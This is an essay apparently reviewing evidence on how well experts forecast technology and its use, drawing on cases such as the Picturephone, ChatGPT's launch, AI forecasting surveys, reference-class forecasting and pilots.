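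Raters also know how things turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that a known outcome was predictable all along. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts included cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A rater in 2002 would naturally think of the internet, though a reader in 1967 might have thought of cheaper telephone calls. Hindsight therefore raises the score of a vague forecast. It also makes a precise forecast that failed look more foolish than it was.

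The rater's sympathies can matter even more. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, claims that 86% of his predictions were right, and admirers repeat the figure, one of them citing a list on Wikipedia as evidence. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7%. A futurist reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate by their own count, well above the score Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener. Open Philanthropy also warns that the staff who make its internal predictions typically score them.

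Loose scoring is a particular problem for forecasts of use, which tend to depend on words like "pervasive" or "commonplace". In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct because someone had developed one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. A generous rater who overlooks this difference can mark a failed forecast of use as correct because the technology exists.

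### Which way the errors lean

The second claim has the least support. Mullins also measured how many years before or after its forecast date each event occurred, and found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. The participants underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But they overestimated climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide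 from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so these forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. Those are errors of +5.0 and +5.9, as large as AT&T's with the Picturephone.

AI researchers' early forecasts of the technology were too optimistic, and their more recent ones have been too cautious. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most visible early predictions underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be to build, and experts have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one of them in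 September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that the error depends on who made the forecast. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Elton's argument about incentives would predict this order, since the leaders were also selling something. But Todd's comparison mostly concerns capability, and none of the scoring studies covers companies' launch forecasts for their own products, where Elton would expect the strongest bias. When forecasting use of their own products, technologists have, for example, greatly overestimated the Picturephone and greatly underestimated ChatGPT's first week.

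### The same forecasters on machines and on people

Wise has the most direct evidence for the third claim. He found that predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. But "effects" is a broader category than use. For example, a prediction that the car would empty the cities could fail even if the forecaster knew exactly how many people would drive.

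Albright's results don't show the same contrast. Bell Labs' summary of his study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), names the nine fields. Lifestyle, which should be closest to what people do, scored 50% or less, but so did Aerospace and Materials. One of the four best-rated forecasts, the "pervasive business use of computers", was about use. One of the four worst, the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, failed on use more than capability, since the United States had already blasted a huge crater in Nevada in 1962 to test the idea.

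A fairer comparison would have the same people forecast both the technology and its use for the same date. In a survey that opened at the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast AI benchmark scores, company revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The errors given here are on the log scale.

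| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.0 |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.1 |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | −0.4 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.9 |
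| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% | +1.7 |

The two errors about people are larger than any of the five errors about machines. The 100% limit on test scores doesn't fully explain the difference. Relative to each figure's actual change during the year, the Cybench error grows to −0.8, but the revenue error also grows to −1.2 and the error on public concern to +2.7.

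Still, this is weak evidence that use is harder to forecast than technology. The survey gave participants a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, based on an old figure for OpenAI, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, an error of −0.5, hardly worse than the error for Cybench. Revenue also depends on prices, and public concern about technology is not a measure of use.

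These forecasters' two errors about people also went in opposite directions, as they underestimated how much AI would earn and overestimated how much it would worry the public. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

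Results from the LEAP panel are evidence against the third claim, because the panel forecast use more accurately than technology. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%, an error of −0.5. On difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was already too low by a factor of more than two before the year began, an error of −1.2.

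*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of events and underestimated revenue. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. But the scenario forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, an error of −0.8. Its revenue forecast for 2025 was closer. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, while AI sped up AI research by less than the scenario had forecast.

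These comparisons also need a common scale, and being off by a factor of two on revenue isn't obviously as bad as being off by a factor of two on a test score. Muehlhauser's suggestion of a baseline would help. A researcher could compare each forecast with a simple rule, such as that the current trend will continue, and check whether forecasters beat the rule by less when they predict what people will do. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters as a group did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the trend, on questions that were mostly about technology and weapons.

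### Forecasters who study people

A poor understanding of people may not fully explain technologists' mistakes, because social scientists also struggle to forecast social change. Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran two forecasting tournaments, described in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023. They gave teams of social scientists past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarization, and racial and gender bias in the United States, and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, which were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simple models and relied on past data.

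The tournaments took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, an unusually hard time to forecast life satisfaction. Many of these measures also change slowly, so a rule that assumes no change is hard to beat. None of the forecasts were about what people would do with a product. But other experts on behaviour have not done better when the question was about technology. Economists overestimated how much AI would speed up METR's programmers, and their error was as large as that of machine-learning experts. Researchers who study judgment expected people to prefer human advice, but people preferred an algorithm's.

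Expertise in the technology may help more than Wise's result suggests. Luu found that the most accurate forecasters were people with deep knowledge of their own industry, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, while every futurist he took from Wikipedia's list did badly. But he chose the accurate forecasters from memory after finding none on the list, so his evidence has the same weakness as the lists of famous mistakes.

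## How forecasters come to be wrong about users

Experts on a technology can still be wrong about its users, and so can experts on people. The causes may lie in how forecasters reason, whom they work for, and what happens between the forecast and the date it covers. Each of the six common explanations implies errors in a particular direction, so we can check it against forecasts whose errors we know.

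### Taking oneself as the user

Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra interviewed the designers of Dutch "digital cities", which gave local communities free access points on the internet. They concluded in 2004 that the designers saw themselves as typical users and relied on their own experience, a practice the researchers named "I-methodology". The essay *I-methodology and user participation*, which reviews this research, suggests a reason besides arrogance. Reaching real users can be expensive or politically awkward, so in some software companies usability staff stand in for them.

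Designers can also build their idea of the user into the product. The sociologist Steve Woolgar argued in 1991 that designers decide who the future users are and limit what they can do. Edison's phonograph, which he designed around dictation, is a good example. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams describe how Woolgar's work became a model for many close studies of design teams. But a close study of one team can't show how much better the team would have done with another method.

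People outside design offices also tend to assume that others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about six in ten other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed that about a third would. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that this assumption isn't always a mistake, because someone who knows nothing else about other people should treat their own choice as a sample of one. It is a mistake for a forecaster who has better evidence or who plainly differs from the users.

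A related problem is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people tap out well-known songs on a table and predict how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers predicted half the time, but listeners recognised only 3 songs out of 120. The virologists may have made the same mistake when they expected 40% of novices with AI to finish their laboratory tasks, since only 5.2% did.

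The curse of knowledge makes forecasts of beginners' performance too high. Forecasters who assume users are like themselves can guess too high or too low, depending on whether they like the product. A. Michael Noll, who blamed Picturephone's failure on a lack of demand, admitted that it had once charmed him too. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* says he designed the Picturephone booth in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. OpenAI's staff were not "that enamored" of the chatbot that became ChatGPT, and they far underestimated demand for it. Altman felt no grief for GPT-4o, and the people who did surprised his company.

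### How far AI experts differ from the public

This explanation works for AI only if the people who build it differ from the people who use it, and they do, at least in what they expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
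| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected more unemployment. The researchers therefore think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about the economy.

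Anthropic's staff have an unusual experience of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. That is possible, but a forecaster who relies on it is using an AI company's staff as the model for workers in general.

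The survey has some weaknesses. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the public sample came from an opt-in online panel, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. The researchers left out "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of the public gave, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Opinions can also change quickly. When the polling firm asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

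Surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2024 found similar gaps between the public and AI experts in general, defined as authors and presenters at AI conferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects the results:

| Expect AI to have a positive effect over 20 years on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
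| School education | 61% | 24% |

Experts and the public differed most about work and much less about elections, where few people in either group expected any good from AI. Experts probably use far more AI at work than other people do, so this pattern is what we would expect if they were generalising from themselves. But the gap could also arise because people who think well of AI are more likely to make a career of it. The index's highlights put the experts' forecast of AI-assisted work hours in 2030 at 80%, but its text gives 18%, which is the LEAP panel's figure.

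A gap in opinion between experts and the public doesn't show who is right. The public has recently underestimated AI's capability by more than experts have, and its forecast of work hours looks low so far. But experts have been wrong too, including the consultants who forecast $40 billion of voice shopping. The gap also doesn't show that experts project their own habits onto others, because Sacher and colleagues asked staff about AI and their own jobs, not what the public would do. A direct test would ask technologists to forecast other people's use, then check whether the heaviest users among them made the highest forecasts.

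Some evidence goes against the idea that forecasters project their own habits onto users. Industry staff on the LEAP panel, who presumably use AI more than most people, made forecasts similar to those of the panel's economists and policy specialists. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 people read an e-mail and rate its sender. Participants told nothing about AI formed almost the same impression as those told that a person had written the e-mail. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, and they would have been more suspicious if they had assumed that others behave as they do. These were ordinary readers judging imaginary senders, so the result is weak evidence of how a product manager forecasts demand.

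### Reasoning from what a system can do

A forecaster can list the tasks people do, mark the ones a system can perform, and assume that people will hand those tasks over. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in an office, workers want its help with 60% of those, and their employer allows it for 70% of the tasks they want help with. AI will then do 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the tasks. A forecaster who considers only what AI can do predicts 50%, about 2.4 times the actual share. Leaving out what workers want and what employers allow can only raise the forecast, because neither share can exceed 100%.

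Forecasters who list tasks and ask which ones a model can do will underestimate uses that need little capability or that nobody thinks of as a task, such as asking for the same story hundreds of times. They may also underestimate the effect of making an existing capability easier to use. OpenAI had offered similar models to developers for months before ChatGPT, and a free chat window added little to what those models could do.

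People often decline help from systems they consider capable. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans for the Anthropic Public Record. According to Oracore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% judged AI at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 48% of respondents put curing diseases among their three biggest hopes for AI, while AI as a therapist and cure for loneliness came last.

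These are stated preferences, and in the studies by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, people used AI more often than other people said they would. Workplace data are better evidence. In the surveys by Bick and colleagues, estimates of which tasks AI can do left much of the difference in adoption between occupations unexplained. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) says that adoption is often slower than many in the technology industry predict.

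Sacher and colleagues asked about capability and use separately to avoid confusing them. Their capability questions were about when AI could match a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. On average, American workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, and Anthropic staff 75%. Quoting these figures as forecasts of use is therefore a mistake.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is the survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Its participants were close on several benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue, even after a correction for the outdated starting figure. If they had assumed that customers would want whatever AI could do, they should have overestimated revenue.

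### Treating the new thing as a better old one

A forecaster who expects a new product to replace an old one can multiply the size of the old market by the share expected to switch. This tends to overestimate how much the old product will lose and underestimate how much people will use the new one for things they never did before. Gartner overestimated the loss when it forecast a 25% fall in searches.

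AT&T thought of the Picturephone as a telephone with a picture and as a substitute for travel, the "next best thing to being there" in the company's phrase. *Why Do Good Ideas Fail?* (Smith, 2021) reports that even corporate customers in AT&T's market studies had trouble finding uses for it that would replace a voice call. AT&T then concentrated on showing documents and added a mirror so that the camera could pick up papers on a desk. Noll says the company's original research had found that businesses needed to send graphics, a need the fax machine later met. Comparing the device with a phone call or a visit drew attention to faces, but many customers wanted to show each other documents.

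In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) studied past expectations of how information technology would change traffic and transport. Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, conclude from their work that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology requires. For example, a forecast of how home working will affect traffic has to count the trips people will make in the time they save, as well as the commutes they will no longer make.

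New products do sometimes replace old ones. Digital cameras almost entirely replaced film, and Sarnoff forecast radio sales well by comparing radio with the phonograph. Comparing a new product with an old one isn't a mistake in itself, and without a comparison a forecaster would have no way to estimate the size of a market before launch. To show that assuming replacement causes errors, a researcher would have to collect forecasts that assumed it, including those that came true, and compare them with forecasts that started from several different products.

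### AT&T's market studies

A forecast can also serve to raise money, sell a product or attract publicity. Elton's argument about incentives explains why such forecasts would be too high, and Noll describes how a company can disregard or distort the evidence against them. Noll had worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and had evaluated new products in AT&T's consumer business. He wrote that the company's own market research had shown that people didn't want a Picturephone at work or at home. AT&T still launched the service, which had cost $500 million to develop. Noll argued that trials and market studies can't be objective inside a large corporation, because once top managers have committed themselves to a product, "market research will be distorted" to show only the positive findings.

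Smith also found that AT&T commissioned many studies and trials over the years, and that managers focused on the favourable ones and discounted significant evidence of misgivings. He attributes this to confirmation bias, which can occur without anyone hiding results.

Some of the evidence was also easy to misread. One summary of Noll's article says that people responded favourably to the Picturephone but did not want to use it themselves. Noll saw the same thing years later in informal polls of his lecture audiences. Some people raised their hands when he asked who would like to see the person at the other end of a call, but very few or none did when he asked who would want to be seen. Several would have paid extra not to have video. A manager who asked only the first question could have reported public interest accurately but badly overestimated demand.

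Noll's account is limited as evidence because he published it in 1992, about twenty years after the events, and people who have worked on a failed project tend to revise their memories to explain the failure. *The Business of Research* (Graham, 1986) explains that Harvard Business School researchers documented the electronics company RCA's VideoDisc project while it was under way because of this problem. Others also give price more weight than Noll does. NYU Poly Archives' *The Echo of Innovation* treats the Picturephone's high cost as the main obstacle, alongside people's satisfaction with ordinary calls.

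AT&T tried again in 1992 with the Videophone 2500, which had a colour picture, worked over an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,500. Noll predicted in the New York Times that it would fail because people's feelings about being seen had not changed. Customers were no more interested than before, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500*.

Companies can persist like this without anyone protecting a career. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin found that managers stay committed to a failing project even when they had no part in the decision to start it. They attribute this to managers giving too much weight to their early optimism when bad news arrives. If they are right, replacing the manager would not be enough to correct the optimism. AT&T's spending also suggests that it believed its forecast, since it would hardly have spent $500 million if it had privately expected a few hundred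 subscribers.

Forecasters who want money don't always forecast too high. When Sarnoff was trying to persuade his company to invest in radio, his figures were exact or slightly low. Some forecasters, such as a company that has to estimate how many users its product will harm, gain from a low number.

Geels and Smit observe that sweeping early promises about a technology tend to give way to more modest assessments. This could happen because promoters promise most when they need money most, or because they learn from experience. The timing of the survey by Sacher and colleagues is equally hard to interpret. They published it on October 16, 2026, less than four weeks before Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors, according to the company's *Announcements*. High expectations among staff could help to sell shares, but the staff had answered an internal poll in August, and the researchers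 state that the answers are not the company's forecast. Comparing a company's confidential forecasts with its public ones would be a better test, because a match would show that the public forecast is at least sincere.

### When the product changes first

Every forecast of use assumes a certain product, price and set of rules, and any of these can change before the date the forecast covers. A price cut makes the forecast too low, and a ban makes it too high. Van der Duin and colleagues add that the need for the product can disappear. Promoters of flying cars expect city drivers to want them as a way to escape traffic jams. But in focus groups, some participants pointed out that giving ordinary cars the automation that flying cars require would probably solve much of the congestion. A forecast based on today's traffic would then be too high, however well the flying cars worked.

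Noll made this kind of error himself. In 1992 he concluded that there was still no evidence of widespread demand for video conferencing. That was a fair judgement of the products on sale, but as a forecast it proved wrong once cameras became cheap and internet connections became fast.

Changes made to a product after the forecast don't explain misses that appear almost at once. The Picturephone had hardly any subscribers a year after its launch, when AT&T was still selling essentially the device it had made its forecast about. ChatGPT passed OpenAI's highest guess within days. This explanation can also become an excuse, because a forecaster can always find something that changed. Forecasters can avoid this by stating the version, price and rules they assume. If those assumptions hold and the forecast still misses, something else caused the miss.

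### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of high demand can help to create it. Hamel and Zanini (2026) say in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* that predictions about AI have provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending. That money pays for data centres and free accounts, which bring in more users, so the forecast turns out more accurate than its reasoning justified. A warning can look exaggerated afterwards because people who took it seriously prevented what it described. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed forecasts in international affairs by the EU's security research institute (EUISS), lists a change of policy among its six reasons for failure and calls it "perhaps the best way to be wrong".

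This explanation is the hardest of the six to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. The available cases suggest that money changes how many people adopt a product more easily than it changes what they use it for. AT&T spent $500 million on the Picturephone but didn't persuade people to buy it. Amazon sold the Echo cheaply, and ownership of smart speakers came fairly close to the forecast, but owners did hardly any shopping with them.

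Researchers can sometimes study cases where the forecast couldn't have changed the outcome. AI companies put safety filters on their models partly because of forecasts that the models could help beginners do dangerous biology. If few beginners succeed, the forecasts may have been too high or the filters may have worked. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the models had their filters switched off, so filters can't explain why far fewer beginners finished than forecasters expected. Unpublished forecasts, such as guesses in an office betting pool, are also useful because they can't have attracted investors or alarmed regulators.

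### Causes the evidence can't yet separate

| Cause | Expected direction of error | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking oneself as the user | Too high for what the forecaster likes, too low for what leaves them cold; too high for beginners' performance | ChatGPT's first week | Industry staff on the LEAP panel, who forecast much as others did |
| Reasoning from capability | Too high for listed tasks, too low for uses nobody listed | Clerical workers, who use AI less than its abilities suggest | AI companies' revenue in 2025 |
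| Expecting replacement | Too high for the old product's losses, too low for new uses | Gartner's forecast for search | Digital cameras |
| Serving funding, sales or publicity | Towards whichever number pays, usually too high | Picturephone | Sarnoff's radio forecast |
| Product, price or rules change | Either | Noll's 1992 view of video conferencing | Picturephone's first year |
| Forecast changes the outcome | Hopeful forecasts look more accurate, warnings look too high | Possibly smart-speaker ownership | Picturephone |

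The Picturephone is the most-studied case, but the first four causes were all present, so their effects can't be told apart. The device worked, people at AT&T admired it and thought of it as a better telephone, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. Each of these would have made the forecast too high. The surprise over GPT-4o is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's staff may have overlooked people's attachment to the model because they didn't share it, or because they judged GPT-5 by its abilities.

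Cases are more informative when the causes push in different directions. In ChatGPT's first week, the staff guessing how many people would use it had a product to sell but no customer to impress, and they guessed low. That counts against the idea that technologists always exaggerate, though it doesn't show whether the staff were judging by their own boredom or by how little the chatbot added to existing models. Sales motives and honest overconfidence are impossible to separate without a company's internal forecasts. When a hopeful forecast attracts investment that pays for a price cut, the forecast's influence can't be separated from the change in the product.

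## How evidence on behaviour can correct a forecast

A forecaster can correct an error without knowing what caused it. If a company's last ten products each attracted about half the users it predicted, halving its next forecast will probably make it more accurate, whether the company exaggerated deliberately or was just too optimistic. But a forecast that gives only a single number for total use is hard to correct with evidence on behaviour, because that evidence usually concerns one step, such as how many people return to a product after trying it.

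### Breaking use into stages

Someone who becomes a regular user of a new service first hears of it, then tries it, returns to it, and uses it for the purpose the forecaster has in mind. The forecast is the number of possible users multiplied by the share who get through each stage:

users for the purpose = possible users × share who hear of it × share who try it × share who return × share who use it for the purpose

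Each share is a percentage of the people who got through the previous stage. Suppose 100 million people could use a service. If 60% hear of it, 25% of those try it, 40% of those are still using it after three months, and 20% of those use it to shop, the forecast is 1.2 million shoppers. A forecaster who misread the 20% as a share of everyone would predict 20 million.

Modest errors at each stage multiply. If all four shares are set 50% too high, the forecast is about five times too high, an error of +2.3 on the log scale used for uptake. But splitting the forecast into stages makes the mistake easier to find afterwards. OC&C came fairly close on how many people would own a smart speaker but was far off on how many would shop with it, a difference that would not have been visible in a single sales figure.

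Adding stages can also make a forecast too low. Each stage multiplies the total by a number below one, so enough stages can make any product look hopeless. It is safer to include only stages whose rates someone has measured, for this product or a similar one.

### Starting from similar cases

Before launch, forecasters have to take the rates from other products. These products form a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw the value of a reference class while working on a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on his team guessed that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ignored this and finished eight years later.

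Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013) retell this story in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* and describe the method in three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, then finds the spread of outcomes in that class, and finally judges where the new project belongs in that spread.

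They also measured how far planners' forecasts miss. For 210 transport projects in 14 countries, they compared the traffic that planners had forecast when deciding to build with the traffic in the first year of operation.

| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 25 | 183 |
| Average actual traffic, compared with forecast | 51% below | 9.5% above |
| Actual traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% of projects | 21% of projects |
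| Actual traffic more than 20% above forecast | none | 28% of projects |

The rail column leaves out two German projects with unusual results. If they are included, actual rail traffic averaged about 40% below forecast. Forecasts did not become more accurate over the 30 years the projects cover, although forecasters often say their techniques have improved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that many of the rail forecasts were deliberately inflated because rail projects compete harder for public money.

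A city that forecasts 100,000 passengers a day on a new rail line can use these figures to correct its estimate. Comparable lines carried 49% of their forecast on average, so its starting estimate should be about 49,000. Only 16% reached 80% of their forecast, so the city has roughly a one-in-six chance of carrying 80,000. Road forecasts need little correction on average, but the planner should give a wide range, since half of them were off by more than 20%.

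The best evidence that such corrections work concerns costs rather than passenger numbers. Britain made reference-class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003, though its transport ministry applies it only to costs. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the average overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after it. The earlier figure covers public procurement in general, while the later one covers 39 transport projects, so Park also compared Britain with the United States, where planners did not use the method. British planners set budgets that should have been enough for 50% of projects, and 62% stayed within budget. American planners set budgets that should have been enough for 70%, and 53% stayed within budget.

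This is good evidence that a record of past misses can correct a biased estimate, but it may not apply fully to forecasts of use. Managers can cut features to stay within a realistic budget, but a realistic passenger forecast does not bring in passengers.

### Turning intentions into purchases

Companies often ask people whether they will buy a product. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reports that in one study, between 70% and 90% of market-research clients said they regularly did so. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) gives three reasons why people's answers differ from what they then do. First, people misreport their intentions, and they tend to exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. Second, their circumstances change, for example when they lose a job or the price falls. Third, the product they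 sincerely planned to buy can be out of stock.

A forecaster can correct for all of this at once by asking people whether they will buy something, then later counting how many bought it among those who said yes and those who said no. Suppose 10% of a group say they will buy a car this year, and 40% of them do. Of the 90% who say they won't, 7% buy one anyway. That makes 10.3% of the group who buy a car, and most of them had said they wouldn't. If 15% say yes the next year, the same rates give a forecast of 12%, so a 50% rise in stated intentions raises the forecast by only about a sixth.

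Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested four versions of this correction on French and American car sales and on American wireless telephone subscriptions. All four were more accurate than extrapolating past sales. Averaging the four forecasts gave errors about a third smaller than extrapolation did. For French cars, the error fell from about 3.3% of annual buyers to 2.3%.

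An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found the opposite, that past sales predicted better than intentions. Armstrong and colleagues tried each team's method on the other's data, and the disagreement remained. They suspect the cause was the earlier data, which had only three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "maybe") and in which intentions and sales came from different samples. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, likewise recommend asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Someone with an old car may not plan to replace it but know there is a one-in-five chance of having to.

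The correction needs a record of earlier purchases, so Armstrong and colleagues draw no conclusion about new products. For those, companies again use a reference class, borrowing the conversion rate from similar products. The error may also run in a different direction for AI. Car buyers and gadget enthusiasts may overstate what they will do, but on the small tasks that Yu, Cheng and colleagues studied, people used AI more often than others said they would. People who take part in a survey of intentions also buy somewhat more than similar people who don't, so asking can itself change the result.

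### Running a pilot for long enough

A pilot gives the real product to a limited number of people and records what they do. Of these methods, only a pilot measures retention for the product itself, provided it lasts long enough. Suppose half the participants are only curious, and half of the curious ones who remain leave each month. The other half find the product useful, and 2% of those who remain leave each month.

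| Time since start | Still using it |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 74% |
| 6 months | 45% |
| 12 months | 39% |

A company that stops measuring after a month and assumes that its remaining users will stay would expect to have 74% of its original users after a year, almost twice the true figure. If it instead assumes that a quarter of the remaining users will leave every month, it would expect to have 3%. After six months, most of the users who were only curious have left, and a forecast that assumes people will keep leaving at the latest month's rate gives 36%, which is close to the true figure.

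Elton lists other requirements that companies and agencies often failed to meet. If the service connects people, enough of them need to have it. The organisers need to study the community before they start, and they should not spend nearly all the money on building the system and leave too little for helping people use it. People also need some assurance that a successful service will continue, or they have little reason to reorganise their work around it. Elton would have someone other than the project's managers evaluate the trial, because judging a service requires more detachment than people committed to making it succeed are likely to have.

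Even a well-run pilot measures use only in the place that hosted it. AT&T and a federal agency tested picture telephones in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona, and the response was encouraging. AT&T stopped marketing the Picturephone anyway, and a niche market eventually emerged for simpler video equipment. A company that had multiplied the Phoenix result by the number of American offices would have badly overestimated demand. Pilots are better at measuring whether people with a use for a product keep using it than how many such people there are.

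### Asking a panel

Some stages depend on events that no pilot covers, such as a change in the law or a rival's price cut. Forecasters can ask a panel about these, as long as each question has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a question to the LEAP panel about when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

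Soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The organisers decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Without a written rule, both sides could have claimed to be right. Forecasters can be asked an equally exact question about a shopping agent, such as what share of account holders will complete a purchase through it in December 2027, as recorded in the company's logs.

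Once some outcomes are known, the forecaster can give more weight to people with better records. Suppose one panelist predicts 10 million users and another predicts 40 million. Their average on the log scale, with equal weights, is 20 million. If the first panelist's past errors were half the size of the second's, the forecaster might give the first prediction twice the weight, which lowers the combined forecast to about 16 million.

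Weighting forecasters by their record helps only if the record is long and covers similar questions. Over five questions, luck matters more than skill. Superforecasters gave the closest estimate of how many novices would finish the biology trial, but they have underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts have. A good record on one kind of question is therefore a weak reason to give someone extra weight on another. Armstrong and colleagues recommend weighting forecasting methods equally when combining them, unless there is a strong case for something else, and that seems a sensible default for people too.

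### Simulated users

Simulated users are language models that companies and researchers instruct to behave like people. Research on how well they predict behaviour gives mixed results. They are inexpensive and available before a product exists, which makes them a tempting substitute for a survey or pilot.

Language models that simulate people do best on averages. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites work in which language models predicted the results of economic field experiments, though less well where gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength. Knowing the direction might be enough to choose between two designs, but a forecast of use also needs the strength.

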